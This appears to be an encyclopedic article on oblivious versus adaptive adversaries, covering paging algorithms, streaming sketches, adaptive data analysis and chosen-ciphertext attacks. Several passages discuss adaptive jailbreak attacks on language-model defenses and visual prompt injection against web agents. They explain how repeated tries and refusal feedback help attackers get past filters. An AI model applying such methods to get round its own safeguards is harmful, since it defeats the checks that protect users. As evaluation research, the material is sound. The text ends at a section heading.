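# Oblivious and Adaptive Adversaries in Security and Machine Learning

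## What it means for an attacker to ignore or respond to a defense

In computer security, cryptography and the theory of algorithms, an adversary is whoever or whatever works against a system. An oblivious adversary acts without regard to how the defense responds, while an adaptive adversary changes its moves based on the defense's design, its responses, or both. The distinction matters mostly for testing defenses. Testers can easily run old attacks against a new defense and count how many it stops, but that count is weak evidence of how the defense would fare against someone who sets out to beat it in particular.

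A defender commits to a defense, meaning any measure for stopping an attack (a filter, a cipher, a drug, a rule), before the attack or hazard arrives. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) named their paper on language-model defenses *The Attacker Moves Second* after this order. Moving second is an advantage only if the attack responds to the defense. The height of a flood does not depend on the height engineers chose for the levee. A recycled attack does not respond to the defense either, even though a person wrote it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which concerns AI programs that browse the web for a user, includes an attacker who reuses malicious pages tuned against a different program and never queries the current target.

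Other attackers study the defense, as in a fraud against one of Britain's largest banks that Anderson and Needham describe in *Programming Satan's Computer*. The bank wanted its cash machines to keep working while its mainframes were busy overnight, so it wrote each customer's encrypted PIN onto the card's magnetic strip, where the machine could check it. But the bank didn't link the PIN to the account number. A man with a card-encoding machine noticed this, changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, and used his own PIN to withdraw that person's money without having to break the encryption.

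### Accident and attack

Worn cards and mistyped PINs would probably never have exposed that flaw. In his 2001 foreword to *Security Engineering*, Schneier writes that a reliable program has to work on "Murphy's computer", where faults occur at random, but a secure program has to work on "Satan's computer", where an intelligent opponent keeps trying to make things fail in the worst way at the worst time.

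Rare failures matter more when an attacker can search for them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical system that fails one time in a billion. A tester who tries a million random cases has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure, and if failures occur only by chance, the system may well be good enough. But an attacker does not sample at random. If there is some way to search for the bad input, the attacker can find it once and then use it every time, so rarity protects the system only to the extent that it makes the search harder.

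The probability of an attack, unlike that of an earthquake, can also depend on what the attacker learns. Risk analysts often multiply the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds, and the damage if it does. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show how this goes wrong when the attacker can do research first. In their example, plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. If the attacker picks B because it is more likely to work, guarding B saves 540,000 lives on average and splitting the defense saves 480,000. Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and turns to A in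 the 40% of cases where it won't. Guarding B still saves 540,000 lives on average, but splitting the defense now saves 576,000. Splitting becomes the better defense even though the defender's estimates for A and B are the same, because the attacker now knows whether B will work before choosing.

Leaving out the attacker's response can make a defense look better or worse than it is. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) notes that analysts overstate a defense's value when they forget that terrorists can switch to another target, and understate it when they forget that a visible defense may deter terrorists from attacking.

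### Fixed attacks, adaptive attacks and success rates

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, sees and can do. Carlini and colleagues also include the attacker's goals. They treat the threat model as part of the defense, because without one the defender's claims may be impossible to disprove by experiment.

A fixed, or static, attack is chosen before the defense exists or without regard to it, while an adaptive attack is built or revised to defeat a particular defense. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) studies membership inference, which means working out whether particular data was used to train a system. One defense removed telltale tokens (the units into which a program splits text) and lowered a naive attacker's score to 0.548, where 0.5 is guessing. An attacker who knew of the defense and measured something else scored 0.694, because the defense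 had removed one clue but not the underlying information.

Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks, or of targets, on which the attacker gets what it wants. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) counts targets, which are harmful behaviors that the attacker tries to draw out of a chatbot. One success in ten tries at a target counts the same as success on the first, so a rate per try would be a different number for the same defense. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, treats success rates as meaningless without a defined threat model.

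### Four questions about an attacker

Four questions pin down most of what matters in a threat model:

- **Design knowledge:** what does the attacker know of how the defense works?
- **Feedback:** what does the attacker observe of the defense's responses to earlier attempts?
- **Search budget:** how many attempts, or how much computation, can the attacker spend?
- **Foresight:** does the attacker choose a step for its later effects, including the defender's likely reply?

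An attacker's knowledge of the defense, the feedback it gets and its budget of tries can vary independently, so they don't form a single scale from weak attackers to strong ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) considers, among others, an attacker who knows how the defender trained a detector but has no access to the detector itself, and so gets no feedback from it. The attacker in Bayoumi and colleagues' main experiment starts out not knowing which defense is in place but reads the chatbot's replies over as many as ten tries. In a control run, the researchers hid the replies, so the attacker learned only that each try had failed. This removed nearly all the feedback without changing the budget.

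An attacker's foresight is separate from its budget and feedback. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits to strike until a day when the chance of success is at least some threshold *p*. This attacker may make only one attempt. A higher threshold means a longer wait but better odds. At the other extreme, a program can make random changes to a message, keep whichever version got furthest, and repeat this for a million rounds. Such a program has a huge budget and plenty of feedback but doesn't plan ahead.

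### Kerckhoffs's principle

In cryptography, a defender should assume that the attacker knows the system's design. This principle dates to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second rule is that the system must not depend on secrecy, and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon's version was "the enemy knows the system". In the modern form given in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), security must lie only in the choice of keys, and designers should consider everything else public.

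The design can stay secret, but a leak should do no harm, because designs tend to leak. A key is small and its owner can replace it quickly, whereas replacing a leaked design means rebuilding every copy of the system.

Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They let the defender keep a few secrets, provided each is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for every input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

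*ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) tests an attack with and without a response to the defense. The attacker trains image classifiers to infer from a chip's power use what the chip is processing, and the defense distorts the power signal by a fixed, public rule. At the defense's strongest setting, one classifier trained on undistorted signals was right 45.5% of the time. When the attacker applied the same rule to the training data and retrained, accuracy rose to 56.5%. The paper therefore classes this kind of distortion as obfuscation rather than a robust defense.

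### Two meanings of "oblivious"

The word "oblivious" has two senses, and they sit on opposite sides of Kerckhoffs's principle.

The older sense comes from the study of online algorithms, programs that must answer each request before seeing the next. In *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues define an oblivious adversary as one who knows the algorithm's full description but must write out every request before the algorithm starts. If the algorithm flips coins, this adversary knows the probabilities but doesn't see the results. The paper also defines two adaptive adversaries, who see the algorithm's answers as they make their requests.

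*Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (2026) gives an example in which a computer keeps one of two memory pages in a fast cache and flips a coin after every miss to decide which page stays. An adversary who can see the flip forces a miss on every request by asking for the page that isn't in the cache. An oblivious adversary can only guess, so the chance that all *n* requests miss is 1/2ⁿ, or about one in a thousand for ten requests.

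In machine learning, "oblivious" usually describes an attacker who does not know that the defense exists. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses the word this way, for an attacker "completely unaware" of the defense. This attacker is far weaker than the oblivious adversary of algorithm theory, who knows everything about the system except its coin flips, a kind of secret that Kerckhoffs's principle permits. A guarantee against an "oblivious adversary" may therefore be a useful theorem in algorithm theory, but in machine learning Carlini and colleagues consider it a bare minimum that gives a defender no information about further attacks.

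Even resistance to oblivious attacks, the minimum for a defense, is easy to misjudge. Lu and colleagues tested MagNet, a defense for image classifiers, on pictures of handwritten digits. They used two attacks made without knowledge of MagNet. A standard one got past it about 10% of the time, while the other did so about 90% of the time.

The meaning of "adaptive", like that of "oblivious", varies between fields. An attacker who reads the published design, writes one attack to defeat it, and sends it without ever seeing a response is adaptive in machine learning but oblivious in algorithm theory. Knowing the field doesn't always settle the meaning, either. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026), a work of learning theory, has an oblivious adversary who knows the correct rule and the distribution of the data, and is unaware only of the particular sample the learner drew.

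### Fifty tries at a filter

Suppose that a filter stops 95% of a collection of recorded attacks. Someone who sends one such attack gets through 5% of the time. Now give that person 50 tries, and suppose that the tries are independent, meaning that each has the same 5% chance whatever happened before. The filter has to win all 50 times, and the probability of that is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The probability that at least one attack gets through is therefore

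1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

Even without learning anything, an attacker who makes 14 tries against a filter that stops 95% of attempts has a better than even chance of getting something through. A filter that stops 99% still lets something through about 39% of the time over 50 tries.

Treating repeated attempts as independent is a strong assumption. If the filter always gives the same verdict on the same message, sending one blocked message 50 times achieves nothing. Real attempts fall between independence and exact repetition. Bayoumi and colleagues tested a layered defense, which hardens the prompt and checks the reply, on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. With one try per behavior, a fixed set of prompts succeeded on 9.7% of behaviors. Ten independent tries at that rate would succeed on about 64%. Their attacker, which had ten tries and could read the replies, succeeded on 45%. Presumably some behaviors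 are much harder to draw out than others, so one failure makes the next more likely.

Feedback can make an attacker's choices depend on the defense. Suppose a message has ten key phrases, each of which the attacker can word in two ways. The filter recognizes one wording of each phrase and blocks any message that contains a recognized wording, but the attacker doesn't know which wordings it recognizes. Only one of the 1,024 possible versions gets through. An attacker who learns only whether a version failed has about a 5% chance of finding it in 50 different tries. If the same filter also reveals how many wordings it recognized each time it blocks a message, an attacker who starts with no more knowledge of its design can get through in at most eleven tries, by changing one phrase at a time, keeping changes that lower the count and undoing those that raise it.

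How much feedback helps an attacker depends on what the refusals reveal and how well the attacker can use it. In Bayoumi and colleagues' control run, on a sample of 100 behaviors, the layered defense failed on 11 under the fixed test, on 41 when the attacker had ten tries with the replies hidden, and on 48 when the attacker could read them. Most of the rise came from the extra tries, and the difference of seven between hidden and visible replies could easily be chance. The run tested only one small model, with another small model as the attacker, and a more capable attacker might learn more from the same replies. Still, the result gives a defender some reason to doubt that vaguer refusals will help much if the number of tries stays the same.

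## Adversaries against randomized algorithms

Researchers have worked out how much an online algorithm gains when the adversary can't see its coin flips, and their standard example is paging.

### Paging and the competitive ratio

A computer keeps K pages of data in a small, fast cache and the rest in a larger, slower memory. When a program requests a page that isn't in the cache (a miss), the computer has to fetch the page and evict another to make room. An offline algorithm, unlike an online one, has the whole list of requests from the start. *Online algorithms* (Albers, 2003) gives the best offline policy, which is to evict the page whose next request is furthest in the future.

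An online algorithm is c-competitive, or has a competitive ratio of c, if on every list of requests

misses of the online algorithm ≤ c × (misses of the best offline policy) + a,

where a is a constant that doesn't grow with the list. For an algorithm that flips coins, the left side is an average over the flips. The comparison with the offline policy allows for hard lists, since a list that never repeats a page defeats any cache.

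When a cache holds two of three pages, exactly one page is always missing. An adversary who can see the cache requests the missing page every time, so the online algorithm never gets a hit. The best offline policy misses at most every second request on the same list, because at each miss it evicts whichever cached page will be requested later. The adversary therefore forces a ratio of 2 between online and offline misses without planning ahead.

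If the requests are random instead, with each page equally likely, any online algorithm misses one time in three. The best offline policy misses once each time the list runs through all three pages. After any request, it takes 1.5 requests on average for a different page to appear and another 3 for the last of the three, so the offline policy misses once per 4.5 requests. The online algorithm misses 1.5 times in the same period, so the ratio is 1.5 rather than 2.

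The same calculation works for K + 1 pages and a cache of K. An adversary who sees the cache forces a ratio of K, while random requests give a ratio of

H_K = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K,

the K-th harmonic number, which grows about as slowly as the logarithm of K. If the ratio is H_K over random lists, then for any given algorithm at least one particular list must be that bad, and an oblivious adversary can pick it in advance. So no randomized algorithm can beat H_K, and Albers cites some that reach it.

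A deterministic algorithm, which flips no coins, can't achieve a ratio below K even against an oblivious adversary, because the adversary can work out what the cache will contain. One common rule, which evicts the page that has gone longest without a request, has a ratio of exactly K. With a cache of two pages, it misses every request in the list A, B, C, A, B, C and so on. With a cache of 100 pages, coin flips cut the best possible ratio from 100 to about 5.2, provided the adversary can't see them.

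The Marking algorithm shows how the coins help. It marks each page when it is requested and, on a miss, evicts a random unmarked page. If every page in the cache is marked when a miss occurs, it first erases the marks and starts a new round. In the three-page case, suppose a round starts with a miss on C, and Marking flips a coin to evict A or B. Whichever of those two the adversary requests next, there is a 50% chance that Marking evicted it. After that, the cache holds both pages of the round, so the round has 1.5 misses on average. With more than K + 1 pages, Marking's ratio can be higher, but never more than 2H_K.

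### The three formal adversaries

Ben-David and colleagues (presented 1990, journal version 1994) classify adversaries by when they choose the requests and how they serve them. How an adversary serves the requests matters because the competitive ratio compares the algorithm's cost with the adversary's cost for the same requests.

- An oblivious adversary writes the whole list in advance and pays the offline minimum for it.
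- An adaptive online adversary chooses each request after seeing the algorithm's earlier answers, but must serve the request itself straight away, before the algorithm does.
- An adaptive offline adversary also chooses requests in response to the algorithm, but pays only at the end, when it can serve the entire list in the best possible way.

These adversaries are equally strong against a deterministic algorithm, since all of them can predict every answer, but their strength can differ greatly against a randomized one. The algorithm that evicts a random page at every miss has a competitive ratio of K against adaptive online adversaries, but an adaptive offline adversary can force a ratio of K × H_K. For a cache of 100 pages, that is about 519, much worse than the 100 that a simple deterministic rule guarantees.

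*Lecture 24* (2018), from a Carnegie Mellon algorithms course, uses an even simpler problem. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 4, without knowing how long the season will last. The best deterministic plan is to buy on the fourth day, which costs at most 1.75 times the minimum. If the length of the season doesn't depend on what the skier does, choosing the buying day at random brings the ratio down to about 1.46. But if an adversary can end the season as soon as the skier buys, no plan can guarantee a ratio below 1.75.

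### Why coin flips add nothing against the strongest adversary

Ben-David and colleagues prove (Theorem 2.1) that if some randomized algorithm is c-competitive against every adaptive offline adversary, then some deterministic algorithm is also c-competitive. The proof treats the problem as a game between a Requester and an Answerer. A position consists of all the requests and answers so far. The Requester wins if the game reaches a position where the Answerer's cost is more than c times the lowest possible cost for those requests.

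Suppose the Requester had a strategy that always won within some fixed number of moves. A randomized algorithm is equivalent to a random choice among deterministic ones, because it could flip all its coins beforehand. The strategy would beat each of these deterministic algorithms, so it would beat any randomized algorithm on average. But the theorem assumes a randomized algorithm that no adversary of this kind can beat, so the Requester has no winning strategy.

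It follows that the Answerer has a safe reply to every request, one that still leaves the Requester without a winning strategy. If every reply to some request left the Requester with a winning strategy, the Requester could already have won by making that request. (This step requires that the number of possible replies is finite.) An Answerer who always gives a safe reply never loses, and since this rule uses no randomness, it is the deterministic algorithm.

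The argument works because the adaptive offline adversary's cost depends only on the requests, so the position alone determines whether the Requester has won. An adaptive online adversary must commit to its own answer before seeing the algorithm's, so the game is more like rock-paper-scissors, where both players move at once and being unpredictable does help.

The proof doesn't show how to find the deterministic algorithm. Ben-David and colleagues cite a result by Deng and Mahajan, who constructed a problem that a computable randomized algorithm solves with a ratio of 1, but for which no computable deterministic algorithm achieves any fixed ratio.

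By Theorem 2.2, if algorithm G is c-competitive against adaptive online adversaries and some algorithm H is d-competitive against oblivious ones, then G is (c × d)-competitive against adaptive offline adversaries. The argument uses an adversary that serves its own requests with H. G's cost is at most c times H's cost. The requests may depend on G's coins but not on H's, so for H they are equivalent to requests fixed in advance, and H's cost is at most d times the minimum. Random eviction in paging, with c = K and d = H_K, reaches this bound exactly. Together, the two theorems imply that if a randomized algorithm has ratio c against adaptive online adversaries, some deterministic algorithm has a ratio of at most c².

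### Answers that give away a hidden matrix

In these games the adversary sees every answer, which in paging means seeing the cache. Many other systems hide their random choices and show outsiders only results computed from them. Those results can still reveal the choices, much as replies from a decryption service can help an attacker in cryptography.

Data-stream sketches are a well-studied case. Suppose a router tracks how many packets each of n addresses has sent, but has too little memory for n separate counts. It can instead keep r running sums, where r is much smaller than n. Each sum adds the counts of some addresses and subtracts the counts of the others, and a coin flip decides the sign for each address. The square of such a sum estimates the total of the squared counts, which shows how concentrated the traffic is. With two counts x and y, the square is either x² + y² + 2xy or x²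 + y² − 2xy, and these average to x² + y². Averaging the squares of many sums gives a good estimate for any stream that doesn't depend on the signs. This method is called the AMS sketch, after Alon, Matias and Szegedy. It is a linear sketch, which means it stores only a fixed matrix times the list of counts.

An attacker can learn about the signs from the estimates. If two addresses have sent one packet each, the true total is 2. An estimate above 2 means the two addresses have matching signs in most of the sums, and an estimate below 2 means they have opposite signs in most of them. An attacker who keeps adding packets whose signs tend to cancel the existing ones can push the estimate further and further below the true total. *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) proves that an attacker who only adds items can, with 99% probability,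 push the AMS estimate off by more than half after a number of updates proportional to the number of sums.

*How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (Hardt and Woodruff, 2012) showed that the problem extends to every linear sketch, however it turns its sums into answers. In the paper's game, Alice holds the hidden matrix. Bob sends her vectors (lists of n numbers), and she tells him whether each one is short or long, seeing only its r sums. Because r is less than n, some nonzero vectors make every sum zero, and Alice can't tell these from the zero vector. Bob would win if he knew the subspace that Alice's matrix measures, meaning the set of directions that affect her sums.

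Bob starts by sending random vectors. Alice sees only the part of each vector that lies in her subspace, so she is more likely to answer "long" when that part is large. The vectors she calls long therefore lean slightly toward her subspace. Each one reveals very little about the subspace, but the main direction that many of them share lies almost entirely inside it. Bob then sends only vectors that are perpendicular to this direction, apart from a little added noise, and repeats the process. After at most r rounds he has found nearly all of the subspace, and Alice has to make mistakes.

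Each answer gives Bob only one bit, and he doesn't need to know how Alice computes it. The number of queries is polynomial in r, and the attack works unless Alice stores almost as many sums as there are counts. Because Bob's computation is also efficient, Alice can't protect herself with cryptography that is secure only against efficient attackers.

Inputs can also depend on earlier answers without anyone meaning harm. Hardt and Woodruff give the example of a grocery store that uses a sketch to estimate its best-selling items and restocks accordingly, which changes later sales.

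### Rationing what the answers reveal

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues model robust streaming as a game in which the adversary sees the current estimate after every update and then chooses the next update. One of their defenses, sketch switching, works because the right answer often changes slowly. If a stream only adds items, the number of distinct items never falls, and it can grow by 10% only about 145 times on its way from one to a million. They call the number of such changes the flip number.

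Sketch switching runs many independent sketches on the same stream but publishes a number from only one at a time. The algorithm repeats the published number until it differs too much from the next sketch's internal estimate. Then it publishes that sketch's estimate, retires the sketch, and moves on to another. While the published number stays the same, the adversary learns nothing new, so it could have chosen its updates in advance. The guarantee against oblivious streams therefore applies to each sketch until its retirement. The number of sketches depends on the flip number (measured for slightly finer steps than the error the user accepts), not on the number of updates.

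Their other general method uses a single sketch with an extremely small chance of failure. Rounding the answers leaves few possible sequences of published numbers, and each sequence leads a given adversary to produce one particular stream. If the sketch is very likely to handle all of these streams at once, it is very likely to handle the one the adversary produces.

Later work reduced the number of sketches needed by combining their answers and adding noise. The noise provides differential privacy, which here means that any one sketch's coin flips have little effect on what the adversary sees. According to *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* (2025), about √t sketches are enough to answer t adaptive queries with this method. A sketch with k measurements can therefore handle about k² queries.

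For a fixed linear sketch, the limit is also about k² adaptive queries. *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (Cohen and Stemmer, 2026) proves that roughly this many are enough to break any such sketch that estimates a vector's length, even if the responder has unlimited computing power, knows the attack, and can change how it answers after every query. The same kind of sketch can answer exponentially many queries in k if they don't depend on earlier answers. The attacker mixes a signal with random noise, uses the answers to find noise that the sketch confuses with the signal, and adds more of it. The responder can withhold the correlations the attacker needs only by answering inaccurately, which already counts as failure.

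Getting past this limit means changing the sketch as the stream goes on or restricting how people use it. Streams that allow deletions were the hard case because an adversary can make the flip number huge by repeatedly adding and removing the same items. Many researchers believed that a robust algorithm for such streams would need memory proportional to n. *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin et al., 2026) refuted this with an algorithm that starts new sketches, with new coin flips, partway through the stream.

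A new sketch has no record of earlier updates. The current counts are z + q, where z comes from updates before the new sketch started and q from updates since. The squared length of z + q is the squared length of z, plus the squared length of q, plus twice their inner product. If z and q are nearly perpendicular, the last term is negligible, and the algorithm can add an old sketch's estimate for z to the new sketch's estimate for q. If they aren't, this sum is wrong, and the algorithm uses the old sketch to detect the error. An error means that q points partly along z, so the algorithm can use q to improve a running approximation of z. Each correction removes a fixed share of the remaining error, so the algorithm needs few corrections and reveals little about the old sketch.

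In November 2026, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, reduced the memory needed for a relative error of ε from about 1/ε⁴ to about 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. At 1% error, memory falls from 100 million units to 10,000. An algorithm needs about 1/ε² even against an oblivious stream, so robustness requires almost no extra memory in this case. However, as Cohen and Stemmer point out, a sketch refreshed in this way no longer gives separate machines one fixed matrix for combining their data.

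### Repeated questions to one dataset

A dataset can play the same role as a hidden matrix. Suppose a research team tests predictors on 1,000 held-out examples whose yes-or-no labels are coin flips, so no predictor can be right more than half the time on new data. An analyst submits 1,000 predictors that guess at random and learns each one's score. The analyst then reverses every predictor that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of them all. The vote will be right on about 79% of the held-out examples but only 50% of new ones. The analyst could have written every predictor except the last in advance. As in Bob's attack on Alice, each answer gives only a weak clue, and the damage comes from combining many of them.

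*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) introduced a formal version of this problem. A mechanism holds n random samples from a population, and an analyst asks for the population average of one function after another, choosing each function based on the earlier answers. Reporting the sample average works well only if the analyst has fixed the questions in advance.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. The analyst can use a training set freely but can reach the held-out data only through the algorithm. For each function, Thresholdout compares the average on the training set with the average on the held-out data. If they are close, the analyst gets only a one-bit confirmation. If they are far apart, the analyst has overfitted, and the algorithm returns an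 estimate with random noise added. With a threshold of several percentage points, nearly all of the random guessers above would get the same confirmation, so the analyst couldn't tell which ones had scored slightly better than half.

Thresholdout can answer a number of questions exponential in n, as long as the analyst overfits no more than about n² times. Each noisy number it returns uses up part of a limited budget, while confirmations use very little. Similarly, sketch switching uses up a sketch only when it publishes a new number, not when it repeats the old one.

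Dwork and colleagues also bound the chance of a misleading step by counting possible histories. If all the answers so far fit into k bits, at most 2ᵏ histories could have led to the analyst's next step. If that step would mislead with probability at most β after any one fixed history, then its overall chance of misleading is at most 2ᵏ × β. Shorter answers lower this bound because they reduce k.

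The 2026 results come close to settling how much data adaptive questions require. Suppose an analyst wants 10,000 answers, each accurate to within 0.01. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, using a fresh sample for every question takes 100 million data points, and the standard method of adding noise takes a million. The November paper by Gribelyuk and colleagues reduces this to about 20,000, close to the proven minimum. Their mechanism divides the data into blocks that check one another's answers and make corrections when they disagree. The blocks that need the strongest protection make the fewest corrections, so little information about them leaks. Gribelyuk and colleagues verified their results in Lean, a proof checker.

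Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that an analyst with unlimited computing power can make any deterministic mechanism fail after about n adaptive questions. Randomized mechanisms can answer about n², again ignoring logarithmic factors in both counts. In the simplest version of the attack, the analyst lists every dataset the mechanism might hold and calculates how the mechanism would answer from each. The analyst then repeatedly asks questions for which any accurate answer rules out a constant fraction of the list. Soon only the true dataset remains, and the mechanism gives a wrong answer to a question tailored to that dataset.

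This is consistent with Theorem 2.1, under which coin flips add nothing against the strongest adversary, the adaptive offline one. That adversary's game has no secrets, since both sides see every request and answer that decides the outcome. In data analysis the mechanism has a sample to hide, and random noise makes each answer consistent with many possible samples. The mechanism also needs many random bits, because an analyst with unlimited computing power can defeat a mechanism with b random bits after about n + b questions. Against an analyst with limited computing power, a deterministic mechanism can still answer about n² questions, provided that pseudorandom generators exist. These stretch a few random bits into a long string that no efficient program can tell from coin flips, and the mechanism can extract the few bits it needs from the sample itself.

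## Non-adaptive and adaptive attackers in cryptography

Modern cryptography also relies on limits to the attacker's computing power. Cryptographers state what an attacker may see and how much it may compute, rather than listing the attacks a cipher should stop. They then try to prove that no attacker within those limits can break the cipher, whatever method it uses.

### Security against every strategy

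In *On the Foundations of Cryptography*, Goldreich (2019) thinks it makes little sense to assume anything about the attacker's strategy, because an attacker who moves second will look for approaches the designer didn't imagine. Goldreich considers only assumptions about the attacker's computing ability justified.

Cryptographers usually limit the attacker to polynomial time. Every scheme has a security parameter k, which is roughly the length of its keys. Honest users need algorithms whose running time is a fixed, small polynomial in k, while the attacker's running time can be any polynomial, however large. The attacker's chance of success must be negligible, meaning that as k grows, it eventually falls below 1/p(k) for every polynomial p. An attacker with a negligible chance can't overcome this by trying repeatedly, as it could with the filter that let 5% of attacks through. If each try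 succeeds with probability 1/2¹²⁸, for example, the chance that any of a trillion tries succeeds is about 3 in 10²⁷.

These proofs are conditional. They typically show that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a problem researchers believe is hard, such as factoring large numbers.

### The chosen-ciphertext game

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1999), in *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, compare several definitions of security for such schemes. Most of them are variations on one game between an attacker and a referee who holds the secret key:

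1. The referee generates the two keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker sends ciphertexts (encrypted messages) of its choice, and the referee decrypts them.
3. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length.
4. The referee flips a coin to pick one of the two, encrypts it, and gives the attacker the result, which is the target.
5. The attacker sends more ciphertexts for decryption. It may send anything except the target.
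6. The attacker guesses which message the target contains.

The attacker's advantage is 2 × (probability of a correct guess) − 1, so it is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right. A scheme is secure if every polynomial-time attacker has a negligible advantage.

The full game is an adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack, or CCA2. Leaving out step 5 gives a non-adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack, or CCA1, also called a lunchtime attack because the attacker is imagined using the decryption machine only while its owner is out. Leaving out step 2 as well gives a chosen-plaintext attack, or CPA. Even then, the attacker can encrypt both messages with the public key and compare the results with the target. A secure scheme must therefore use randomness, so that encrypting the same message twice gives different ciphertexts.

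"Non-adaptive" has another meaning when applied to CCA1 attackers. A CCA1 attacker can choose each query based on earlier answers, but none of its queries can depend on the target.

Bellare and colleagues defend the rule in step 5 against the objection that it is artificial, since an attacker with access to a decryption machine could presumably use it on the target too. They reply that much the same situation arises when two computers use encryption to agree on a key. They also advise against reading the game too literally, because its purpose is to identify schemes that designers can safely build into larger systems.

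### What the later queries add

A scheme can be CCA1-secure without being CCA2-secure. Any CCA1-secure scheme remains CCA1-secure if every ciphertext ends with an extra random bit that the decryption algorithm ignores, because the bit reveals nothing. But a CCA2 attacker can flip that bit in the target ciphertext and submit the result for decryption. The referee has to decrypt it because it differs from the target, and the attacker learns the target's message.

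The altered scheme is malleable, meaning an attacker can turn one ciphertext into another that encrypts a related message. In a sealed-bid auction, a malleable scheme might let a bidder turn a rival's encrypted bid into an encryption of that bid plus one, without learning the amount.

Later queries can still help an attacker when non-malleability is required. Bellare and colleagues construct a scheme that is non-malleable against CCA1 attackers but that a CCA2 attacker can break with two later queries. The decryption algorithm also computes a random-looking tag for any ciphertext on request, and it decrypts any ciphertext submitted with its correct tag. A CCA2 attacker requests the target's tag and then submits the target with the tag attached, which counts as a different ciphertext. A CCA1 attacker can collect as many tags as it likes, but only before the target exists, and tags for other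 ciphertexts don't help.

Another of their schemes is non-malleable under CPA but not secure under CCA1. Its public key includes a random string u. Decrypting u (in a special format) returns a hidden string v, and decrypting v returns the secret key. The attacker needs only two queries, but the second depends on the answer to the first. If it had to submit all its queries at once, it would have to guess v.

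CCA2 security implies all the other notions, including non-malleability. An attacker who could turn the target ciphertext into a related one could ask for the decryption of the new ciphertext and so learn something about the target. Bellare and colleagues therefore suggested that "chosen-ciphertext attack" should mean the adaptive kind by default.

### Decrypting a message with yes-or-no answers

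Researchers built these schemes to prove a theoretical point, but real systems were also vulnerable, even though they did not return decrypted messages to strangers. Bleichenbacher showed in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (1998) that an attacker needs only one bit of information per query. Web servers were revealing that bit in their error messages.

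The attack relies on the fact that in RSA, a widely used public-key system, an attacker can multiply a hidden message by any number s without knowing the message. RSA treats a message as a number m and encrypts it as c = mᵉ mod n, where n and e are public and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. If the attacker multiplies c by sᵉ, the result decrypts to m × s mod n.

The standard, PKCS #1, specifies how to format a message before encrypting it. The block starts with the bytes 0 and 2, followed by at least eight random nonzero bytes, a zero byte, and the data. SSL, the protocol that secured web connections before TLS replaced it, used this format to send a secret from browser to server. If a decrypted block didn't have the right format, the server returned an error.

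Any block that starts with 0 and 2 lies in a narrow range when read as a number. For a 1,024-bit key, it is at least 2B and less than 3B, where B = 2¹⁰⁰⁸. If the server accepts the ciphertext for some multiplier s, the attacker learns that

2B ≤ (m × s mod n) < 3B.

Multiples of m wrap around each time they pass n, so this condition holds only if m lies in one of many narrow, evenly spaced bands. The attacker keeps the parts of these bands that fit what it already knows about m. Another successful multiplier gives a different set of bands, and soon only one short interval is left.

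Up to this point the attacker has been searching blindly. On Bleichenbacher's cautious assumptions, a random number has the right format about once in 364,000 tries. Once the attacker has narrowed m to a single interval, it can choose multipliers that would give a valid block for about half the values in the interval. The chance of acceptance then rises to about one in eleven, and each acceptance cuts the interval roughly in half. The attacker repeats this about a thousand times, until only one possible value of m is left.

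The attack takes about 1.1 million queries, close to 2²⁰. Almost all of them are needed to get the first three acceptances, and the thousand halvings together take only about 11,000. In Bleichenbacher's tests against a simulated server, the attack took between 300,000 and 2 million queries. The attacker knows the whole design, as Kerckhoffs's principle assumes, and gets very little feedback from each query, but can make many queries and uses every answer to choose the next one.

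Better authentication later in the exchange doesn't help, because the server reveals the bit before the attacker has to prove anything. Making the error messages identical isn't always enough either. If a server checks a digital signature only when the format is valid, it replies faster to an invalid block, and the attacker can infer the bit from the response time.

### Twenty-eight years of patches

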